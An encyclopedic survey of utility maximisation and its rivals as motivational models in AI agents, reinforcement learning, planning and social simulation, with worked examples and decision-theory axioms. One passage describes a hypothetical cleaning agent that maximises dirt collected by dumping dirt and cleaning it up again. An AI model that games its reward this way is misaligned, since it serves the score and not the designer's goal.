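# Utility maximisation as the standard model of motivation in artificial agents and social simulation, and its alternatives

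## Utility, reward and the choice of an action

Utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions. An agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers, and takes the action whose outcomes have the highest number on average. Economists use the rule to model consumers and investors, engineers build it into robots and game-playing programs, and social scientists use it to determine what simulated commuters or farmers do. In each case it serves as a motivational model, which is the part of an agent's design that determines why it chooses one action over another.

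As alternatives to utility maximisation, designers have built agents that accept the first option that is good enough, agents that keep several needs satisfied, and agents that do what their group expects of them. Comparing the approaches requires defined terms, because researchers use words such as "goal", "reward" and "rational" for quite different parts of an agent.

### Agents and preferences

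Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. People, robots with cameras and motors, and programs that read keystrokes and write files all qualify. So does a pocket calculator, though Russell and Norvig add that viewing it as an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), reserve it for an entity that can deliberate, usually a person. Artificial agents need only meet Russell and Norvig's definition.

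An agent prefers option A to option B when it takes A to be the more desirable or choiceworthy of the two. A utility function represents such preferences as numbers, which is possible only if the preferences meet certain consistency conditions. The preferences need not be selfish. As Briggs points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone may prefer giving money to charity to spending it on lavish dinners. The charitable outcome then has the higher utility. Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure, but decision theorists today generally use it as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for.

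### A small choice with numbers

Briggs gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0.

| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

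The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

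Suppose the outcomes keep their order but the distances between them change, with 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. Carrying the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it behind. The choice changes because the middle outcome, which was halfway between the worst and the best in the first version, is now only a third of the way up. Since the walker has a 0.4 chance of staying dry without the umbrella, carrying it scores higher only if the middle outcome is more than 0.4 of the way up. An agent choosing under uncertainty therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

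Gambles offer a way to measure those gaps. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until the traveller likes it exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the lottery then gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both scales lead to the same choices, because utility has no natural zero or unit.

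For the same reason, one person's utilities cannot meaningfully be added to another's. Two travellers may give identical answers about the lottery even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. A modeller who sums utilities across a simulated population is therefore making an extra assumption about how to compare people.

### Reinforcement learning, planning and agent-based models

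Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a loop in which the agent selects an action and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, a number that the agent seeks to maximise over time. A reward belongs to a single step and a utility to a whole outcome, so the agent has to add up its rewards to compare courses of action. Suppose a delivery robot can get a reward of 3 now and nothing afterwards, or recharge now for no reward and get 5 at the next step. If it weights all rewards equally, it recharges. Many designs discount later rewards, and if one step of delay halves a reward, recharging is worth only 2.5 and the robot takes the 3. Richard Sutton has proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising an expected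 sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find the exact conditions under which that is true.

Automated planning looks for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal before the agent starts to act. The planner needs a model of the world that predicts the effects of each action, and a description of the situations it should aim for. A taxi at a junction can turn left, turn right or drive straight on, and the correct choice depends on its destination. A goal alone only distinguishes situations where it has been reached from those where it has not. Russell and Norvig argue that this is often too crude, since many routes get the taxi to its destination and some are faster, safer or cheaper than others. Utilities grade the routes, specify the trade-off when speed and safety conflict, and allow the planner to weigh the importance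 of a goal against the odds of reaching it.

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents that act and interact. The researcher creates a population and gives each member attributes and a decision rule. At each time step, the agents observe their surroundings and act, which changes what the others will face next. The researcher then examines the group-level patterns that result, such as a traffic jam or a pattern of land use. Researchers have just as much choice of decision rule in social models without interacting agents. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in guidance on predicting behaviour, cites a study in which Rounsevell and colleagues predicted crop rotations by assuming that farmers maximise profit. An agent-based version would make each farm an agent, whose decisions could alter prices or water supplies for its neighbours.

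### Three questions for any motivational model

Every motivational model specifies, if only by default, what the agent cares about, how it combines its concerns and which rule it uses to choose an action. The walker cares about dry clothes and free hands, combines the two into one utility for each outcome, averages these utilities for each action, and chooses the action with the highest average. Philosophers divide expected utility theory in a similar way. Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the utilities, the probabilities and the rule that combines them, so a critic can reject one component and keep the others.

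A modeller can make the first answer much richer without changing the other two. For example, an agent with ten euros to divide between itself and a stranger can keep eight and give two, or split the money evenly. If utility is just the money kept, the options score 8 and 5, and the agent keeps eight. To make the agent care about fairness as well, the modeller can subtract 0.6 for every euro of difference between the two shares. Keeping eight then scores 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, while the even split still scores 5, so the agent shares equally. The agent seems to have a different character, but it still gives each option a single number and picks the option with the largest.

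*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) surveys robots whose designers express needs and motivations through utility. Their models assign a utility to each state the robot could be in, and the robot reaches its goals by moving through states of increasing utility. Such a robot can have many needs and still simply maximise utility.

On the second question, the economist Amartya Sen doubted that one ranking could fully describe a person. According to Briggs, Sen suggested in 1977 that it takes three: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments, which may require the person to act against both. The fairness term above handles sympathy well enough. Commitments are harder, because the fairness term trades them off against self-interest, while Sen's proposal keeps the two separate.

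Adding terms to a utility function also makes a model harder to test. The economist Hodgson distinguishes maximising explicit payoffs, usually money, from maximising utility in general. Many experiments have refuted the first as an account of how people behave. They have not refuted the second, but Hodgson objects that a definition of rationality broad enough to include altruism is unfalsifiable. The objection is right about any model whose author may add a new term after each surprising choice. It is much weaker when the modeller fixes the terms and weights beforehand. For example, a model in which an agent's utility falls by exactly 0.6 per euro of inequality makes predictions that could be wrong.

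The decision rule can also change while the scores stay the same. For example, the fair-minded agent could accept the first option it finds with a score of at least 4. It would then keep eight euros if it considered that option first.

### The judge's score and the agent's driver

An outside judge can use a numerical measure of success to compare agents, and an agent can use it to choose its own actions. Russell and Norvig call the judge's score a performance measure. They insist that it should rate what happens in the environment rather than the agent's opinion of itself, since an agent that scored itself could get a perfect score by deceiving itself.

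In Russell and Norvig's vacuum-cleaner world, the agent is scored on a measure that it doesn't use to choose its actions. There are two squares, and the agent perceives which one it is on and whether there is dirt there. Its program tells it to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. It earns one point per clean square per time step, over 1,000 steps. Provided that clean squares stay clean and the sensors work, no other agent can expect a higher score. The agent is therefore rational by Russell and Norvig's definition, even though its program contains no utilities and doesn't compare options.

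If the judge now deducts a point for every move, what drives the agent stays the same. The program keeps moving between two clean squares and earns one point per step, while a cleaner that stood still would earn two.

Another problem arises when a designer builds an agent to maximise a score meant for evaluating it. Suppose the score is the amount of dirt collected in a shift. A buyer could use it to compare ordinary vacuum cleaners without much harm, but an agent that chooses its actions to maximise it can clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's utility function as an internal copy of the performance measure, and add that maximising utility is rational by that measure only if the two agree.

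Reinforcement learning sits between the two jobs. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case where the agent itself holds the preferences from the more common practical case, where a designer has a goal for a separate learning agent to pursue. In the second case, the reward expresses the designer's judgement, and training uses it to adjust the agent's policy, the mapping from situations to actions. Once training stops, the policy may run without computing or using any reward. An observer who knows which reward trained a system therefore knows how its designer scored it, but not necessarily what drives its choices now.

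### Choosing as if, and choosing by calculation

Russell and Norvig hold that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximise. The one-line vacuum cleaner meets that description although its program contains no such function. On the as-if reading, a utility model only predicts which option an agent will choose. The process reading also takes the model to describe how the agent chooses: it holds utilities internally, weights them by probabilities and compares the results. Anyone can check whether a simple program works this way by reading its code, but researchers have to infer the process in people from response times, eye movements and neural activity.

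Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic statement of the as-if reading in 1948, in a passage reproduced in Starmer's *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004). They granted that nobody seems to consult a utility curve before gambling or buying insurance, but claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They held that this hypothesis should be judged solely by the accuracy of its predictions. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), economists still tend to favour this reading, while philosophers tend to regard utilities as psychologically real. Dietrich and List defend the realist reading in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), comparing preferences to electrons, which are also not directly observed. Okasha prefers the realist reading for describing how people choose, but argues that a theory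 of how they ought to choose needs the as-if reading.

The same experiment can count against the process reading of utility maximisation but not the as-if reading. Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, tracked people's eyes while they chose between gambles. One gamble paid €9.30 with a probability of 20% and €0.40 otherwise; the alternative paid €3.80 with a probability of 88% and €2.20 otherwise. The averages are about €2.18 and €3.61, but few people could work that out in the ten seconds or less that participants took, which counts against deliberate calculation of weighted sums. The difference between the averages nevertheless significantly predicted people's choices, and an as-if model only has to predict choices. Fast, automatic weighing also remains possible, so the result rules out only the version of the process reading in which people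 calculate deliberately.

Rival theories have similar problems as descriptions of how people decide. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015) found in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* that eye movements varied very little over the course of a choice. This fits neither prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses with distorted probabilities, nor the priority heuristic, in which they check one reason at a time. People tended to choose the gamble they looked at more often, and this tendency was largely independent of the payoffs and probabilities shown. The finding also matters for the as-if reading, because a model that uses only payoffs and probabilities leaves out information that helps predict the choice.

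Neuroscientists have looked for utilities in the brain. The firing of many neurons correlates with the value that an animal or person seems to place on an option, but this does not show that the neurons' function is to encode value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reject the idea that any part of the brain has this function. By contrast, *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, a paper in *eLife*, cites experiments by Ballesta and colleagues (2020), who used electrical stimulation to show a causal link between choices and the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. Stimulation is stronger evidence than correlation, but it supports the claim that value signals take part in choosing, which is weaker than the claim that the brain computes an expected utility for each option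 and chooses the option with the highest.

Wrong predictions are the evidence that counts against the as-if reading. Friedman and Savage also tried to support this reading in 1952 by arguing that the consistency principles behind expected utility are so appealing that few people would deliberately violate them. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle without behaving in accordance with it, so the argument needs some evidence that people's beliefs about how they ought to choose govern how they do choose. A tested theory of how the mind makes choices could supply that evidence, for example, but using one would mean giving up the as-if method.

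## How numerical success measures came to drive agents, and how common they are

Friedman and Savage only wanted to predict people's choices, so they could leave open how people reach them. But engineers who build an artificial agent have to write a procedure that produces its choices. Researchers in machine learning and planning adopted numerical measures of success largely because the numbers made such procedures possible. Social scientists took their measures from economics, and many later turned to agent-based models to escape the assumptions of economics.

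### Machine learning: a number to learn from

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied decisions that come in stages, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each month. Comparing every plan soon becomes impractical, since three options a month give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans for ten months. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, starts with the last month and works backwards. It finds the best option for each situation the warehouse could be in that month, then uses the results to find the best options for the month before. With five possible situations each month, this takes 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 evaluations.

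The calculation at each stage is known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the best total the agent can expect from situation s onwards. For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward r to the average value of the situations s′ that might follow, weighted by their probabilities P. The delivery robot in the previous section had a discount factor γ of 0.5, so recharging is worth 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

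The equation handles both delay and uncertainty, but it requires a measure of success that builds up step by step. The agent can then use one number to summarise everything that might happen after a given situation. If success depended on the whole history, the description of each situation would have to include that history, and the equation would reduce the computation much less.

Bellman's method also needs to know the probabilities in advance, but reinforcement learning researchers found ways to do without them. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and corrects it after every step. Suppose the robot's estimate for recharging is 1. It recharges, receives no immediate reward and reaches a position from which it expects a future reward of 5. With the same discount, the new evidence puts the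 value of recharging at 2.5. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error each time, its new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (2.5 − 1) = 1.15. Because rewards and estimates are numbers, the algorithm can calculate which way to adjust and by how much, which it could not do from an instruction like "deliver parcels sensibly".

Scores also made it easier to compare systems. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested a learning program on 49 Atari video games and put the results on a common scale, with random play at 0% and a professional human games tester at 100%. The program learned from a cruder measure than the scores used to judge it. During training, its developers reduced every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different points systems.

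Sutton had meanwhile turned the field's working assumption into a general claim about goals. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues trace to 2004, is that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives step by step. This is weaker than saying that every creature with a goal has such a signal inside it. Bowling and colleagues take "well thought of" to require that some reward rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

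They also explain why the hypothesis matters so much to the field. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

The reward hypothesis concerns what an agent wants. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim about what an agent becomes able to do. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel trying to survive needs to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, so its perception and memory develop in the service of one reward. Silver and colleagues extended the argument to language, social intelligence and general intelligence.

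For this to work, a single reward has to cover several concerns. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that Silver and colleagues think a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues see methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and argue that "a solution to a specialised problem does not usually generalise". Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry.

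Developers of language models needed a way to score whole answers. One solution was to have people compare answers, train a second model to predict their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results and coding tasks with tests. The Allen Institute for AI named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it widely known in January 2025 with its R1 model.

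In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the two correct ones. If all eight are wrong, they all match the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

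An automatic checker can grade millions of answers cheaply and consistently, which makes many rounds of training practical. Relying on one also steers training towards tasks that a program can grade. Unit tests can check whether a sorting function works, but no comparable test exists for whether a condolence letter is tactful.

### Planning: from reaching goals to weighing them

Planning began with goals that contained no numbers. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planning program for the robot Shakey. STRIPS describes the world as a collection of facts, and each action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. For example, pushing a box from room A to room B requires the robot and the box to be in room A. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are in room B. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end,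 so a plan with thirty steps satisfies it as fully as a plan with three.

Attaching a cost to each action lets a planner prefer the shorter plan. The idea predates STRIPS. Nilsson had already worked with Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael on A*, a 1968 algorithm that finds the lowest-cost route through a network. Costs can guide the search as well as rank the finished plans. A* adds the cost of a partial route to an estimate of the remaining cost, and extends the route with the lowest total first. It extends a route that has cost 6 and needs about 5 more before one that has cost 4 and needs about 9 more.

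Numerical measures also let researchers compare planners that all reach the goal. In the 2008 International Planning Competition, planners could earn up to one point for a valid plan, depending on how close its cost was to that of the best known plan. A planner whose plan cost 25 when the best cost 20 would score 20/25 = 0.8.

Costs do not help when an agent has more goals than it can reach. Suppose a planetary rover has ten units of battery power and three rock samples to collect. The samples are worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and collecting them takes 6, 5 and 4 units of power. Collecting all three would take 15 units, so a planner that must achieve every goal returns no plan. If the samples are soft goals, which the rover may skip for a penalty, it can collect the ones worth 8 and 5 points, using exactly ten units.

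Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner showed in 2009 that a planner needs no special mechanism for soft goals. The designer can let it abandon a goal and incur a penalty equal to the goal's value. The rover incurs a penalty of 7 for leaving the middle sample behind, the smallest penalty possible. A planner that only minimises costs will find that solution.

Handling uncertainty required a larger change, because STRIPS assumes that every action has its intended effect, whereas a rover may get stuck. Decision-theoretic planners compare the expected utilities of whole courses of action, much as the walker did with the umbrella. Since the best next step depends on what has happened so far, they look for a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

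In the 1990s many planning researchers adopted the Markov decision process for this purpose, which also underlies Bellman's equation and most of reinforcement learning. Planning without utilities remains useful when any plan that works is good enough.

### Social simulation: from games to agents

Economists, by contrast, wanted to predict how large numbers of people would respond to new conditions. If a consumer has a fixed utility function and a budget, economists can use the theory to calculate what the consumer will buy when a tax raises the price of petrol. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a theory of games for situations where the best choice also depends on what others do. Political scientists and sociologists later used both theories to study voting, protest and family life.

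The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. In a common version, two players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who maximise their points in a single round both defect and get 1 each.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play this game against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. It did not calculate points. Axelrod used the points to compare the programs, and in a further simulation he let the programs multiply in proportion to their scores, though each one still followed its own fixed rule.

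Fixed rules became common in agent-based models. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, households move only when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), modellers have traditionally encoded agents' behaviour in simple decision rules. Some of those rules still involve maximising. In Sugarscape, a well-known simulated society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, an agent goes to the free site with the most sugar within its field of vision.

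Agent-based modelling came into wide use in the social sciences around 2000, about ten years later than in ecology, according to Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017) in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*. Much of its appeal in economics was that it could relax the conventional assumptions of economic models, an ability Axtell and Farmer (2025) emphasise in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. Jamali and Lazarova-Molnar (2026), in *Agent-based modeling and simulation for economic markets*, count limited rationality and limited information among its advantages. They nevertheless define an agent's goals as "the objective function", but add that in simple agents the goals may only be implicit in the rules.

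Reinforcement learning has since given modellers a new reason to use maximising agents. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) criticises fixed rules, such as a constant savings rate, because they often fail to capture how people adapt. With reinforcement learning, the modeller specifies what the agents should maximise, and the agents learn how. In one line of work on taxation, simulated workers learn strategies for earning income while a simulated government learns which policies to set. The modeller doesn't have to guess everyone's response to a new tax, but the results are harder to understand because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

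### How common is utility maximisation in social simulation?

Maximisation is the default in models of whole energy systems, and land-use modellers who use an explicit theory usually choose an economic one. But it would be misleading to call maximisation the default in agent-based models generally. In the reviews of land-use and household-energy models, most decision models do not implement an established theory of behaviour, and many use rules their authors devised for the purpose.

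The largest count for land use comes from *Theoretical foundations of human decision-making in agent-based land use models* (Groeneveld, Müller and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 134 papers. Most of the decision models had no explicit basis in a specific theory, and those that did mostly relied on economic theories, such as that of the rational actor. A 2016 conference version of the review, with the same title, describes psychological theories as the exception. It also found that the factors modellers included had no strong relation to the place they were studying, or to whether it was rural or urban, which suggests that the modellers' own habits considerably influenced the design.

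A model can contain maximisers without an explicit theory. For example, a modeller may have farmers plant the most profitable crop without citing any economist, and the review would count that model as having no theory. The review's results therefore show how rarely modellers justify their decision rules, but not what share of agents maximise something.

Smaller and more recent studies of land use don't establish that share either. Huber, Bakker and colleagues examined 20 models in *Representation of decision-making in European agricultural agent-based models* and found far fewer attempts to represent emotions, values, learning or social interaction than long-term decisions and farm closures. They note that for many farmers the way of life may matter as much as the income. In *Modelling Socio-Psychological Drivers of Land Management Intensity*, Hotz, Brown and colleagues (2026) still describe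 many land-use models as rooted in economic rationality, but they cite Groeneveld and Huber for this, so their statement is not evidence about models built since those two studies.

*Bridging behavioral theory and household energy decisions* (2025) covers 71 agent-based models, from 2009 to 2024, of household energy decisions such as buying solar panels or charging a car at night. Only 13 (18%) implemented a behavioural theory or framework. In 35 (49%), the modellers gave no reason for the factors they included. Economic features such as prices and payback periods were the most common type of factor, but a household can respond to prices without maximising utility, for example by buying panels once their price falls below a set level.

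The reviewers suspect that modellers choose factors partly because they are easy to program. They point to the popularity of the theory of planned behaviour, which explains intentions by attitudes, social pressure and a person's sense of control. These parts are easy to code separately. The explanation is plausible, but when modellers don't state a reason, their silence is only weak evidence of what the reason was. The reviewers also cite a 2022 study by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, in which half of the papers on changes in mobility used simplified rules that did not come from established behavioural theories.

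Rational choice is much more prominent in models of social norms, although one might expect to find the alternatives there. *Modeling social norms in social-ecological systems* (Prawitz, Schwarz and Donges, 2026) reviewed 153 studies, including many that used game theory. It found that 94 did not refer to any theory of behaviour beyond rational choice, and only 48 built such a theory into the model. The review left rational choice out of its count of theories because nearly all the articles mentioned it. These mentions show that researchers treat rational choice as the common reference point, though they do not prove that the agents in the models maximise.

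Many of these models make the norm part of a payoff, so they represent social influence but still compare behaviours by their payoffs. In one common form, the payoff of a behaviour is its ordinary utility plus a weight multiplied by the share of people who already do it. Suppose recycling has a utility of 2, not recycling has a utility of 3, and the weight is 4. If 30% of people recycle, the payoffs are 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2 for recycling and 3 + 4 × 0.7 = 5.8 for not recycling, so recycling declines. It spreads only if more than 62.5% of people already do it.

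In economics, Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti (2021), in *Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature*, examined 90 of the most-cited papers on agent-based models and found a neoclassical influence in 61%. The influence declined after the 2008 financial crisis. Neoclassical theory assumes that agents choose what is best for them given their preferences and the prices they face, but the reviewers also counted models with irrational agents if the neoclassical equilibrium was treated as an ideal to compare them with. The share of papers with maximising agents is therefore probably below 61%. Gallegati is the most prolific author in the literature under review, so the reviewers were partly classifying their own work.

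Maximisation is most clearly the default in energy-system models. These models typically calculate the cheapest way for a region to meet its energy demand, and Galster (2025) notes that only a few include behaviour other than minimising costs or maximising utility. Most have no interacting agents, so they provide little evidence about practice in agent-based modelling.

Modellers' accounts of their work are more varied than the usual criticism suggests. Wijermans, Scholz and colleagues (2023) write in *Agent decision-making* that researchers tend to represent people as perfectly informed, rational optimisers. In July 2021 they asked social simulation modellers what their agents' decisions typically involve and what they would like to include in future. The 117 respondents could choose any number of items.

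| Part of the agent's decision-making | Include it now | Would like to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations or goals | 69% | 34% |
| Influence of other agents | 68% | 29% |
| Memory of past experiences | 66% | 38% |
| Different decision rules in different situations | 50% | 30% |
| Limits on knowledge | 45% | 29% |
| Social norms | 42% | 41% |
| Values | 23% | 38% |
| Culture | 18% | 38% |
| Emotions | 15% | 39% |
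| Ability to work out new rules | 10% | 48% |

The article says that over 70% of respondents use goal-oriented decisions, although its data show 81 of 117 (69%). Emotions and culture are each used by fewer than 21%, and modellers would like to use them much more often. But almost half of the respondents already limit what their agents know, and half let agents change their decision rules with the situation. Neither practice fits a perfectly informed optimiser that always chooses in the same way.

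The sample may not represent the field, because Wijermans and colleagues recruited through a social simulation mailing list and their own contacts, and people interested in decision-making may have been more likely to reply. They also counted modellers rather than models, so someone who had built twenty models had the same weight as someone who had built one. Most importantly, the item on goals does not identify utility maximisers. Modellers would tick it whether their agents look for the best possible flat or take the first one they can afford.

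## When a preference can be represented by one number

An agent looking for the best flat must be able to compare any two flats, and an agent that takes risks must also be able to compare gambles. A utility function can represent these comparisons only if they are consistent in certain ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions as part of their theory of games, and modern versions of their theorem use four conditions.

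### Four conditions on preferences

In the table, A ≿ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. Each letter stands for a sure outcome or a lottery. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
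| Transitivity | Its comparisons never run in a circle | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | Some lottery between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

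By the theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u for which:

A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with the traveller's trips to Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. The theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so an agent that breaks any one of them has no such function. Yet each condition conflicts with something many people care about.

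Completeness rules out incomparable values. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the album, the person may still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh.

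The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). That paper represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of a single one. For example, one function might value the egg at 900 and the album at 100, and another might value them at 200 and 800. If the agent prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher, adding a dollar to either option will not make the agent prefer it.

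Forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for training AI systems generally have to pick one of two options, and calls the procedure "flawed from the start". That criticism is too strong where people can easily compare the options. But a choice alone doesn't show whether someone preferred the chosen option, was indifferent or couldn't compare the two.

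Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. If the only options are staying at home and mountaineering, the person goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Each choice makes sense by itself, but no ranking of the three options fits all three choices.

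Independence conflicts with caring about how a lottery is run. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. Independence requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be as good as each of them, so it rules out her preference for giving both children a fair chance.

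Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages cause a similar conflict. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most one noise complaint a day. Plan A delivers 10 parcels a day and causes one complaint. Plan B delivers 14 but causes two, which exceeds the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company uses a third plan, which delivers 4 parcels and causes no complaints, on a randomly chosen half of the days. Using A on the other days gives an average of 7 parcels and half a complaint a day, while using B gives 9 parcels and one complaint. Both combinations are within the limit, so the company prefers the one with B.

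Continuity rules out duties that no gain can outweigh. A doctor might like money but refuse any chance of betraying a patient for it. A lottery between "money, no betrayal" and "betrayal" is then worse than "no money, no betrayal" at every probability of betrayal above zero, and better at zero. Continuity requires a probability at which the two are equally good, and there is none. In 1953 Melvin Hausner showed that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are lists of numbers. The doctor could compare options by duty first and use money only to break ties. Few people follow such a rule consistently, since anyone who drives to a shop for sweets accepts a small risk of death for a minor pleasure.

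### From utilities to rewards

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward for each step, while the theorem assigns utilities to whole outcomes. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by treating the agent's history, everything it has observed and done, as the outcome. The agent or its designer has preferences over lotteries between histories. If these preferences meet the four conditions, every history h has a utility, and the reward for a further step t can be the utility that the step adds:

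r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so Sutton's reward hypothesis holds almost trivially. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it requires a complete memory of the history. Most reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

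Markov rewards require a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and suppose that the same step t comes before each. The gap between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends on t and not on A or B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues express the condition without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. Writing γ for γ(t):

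1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

One direction of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation for the gap then becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h). Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

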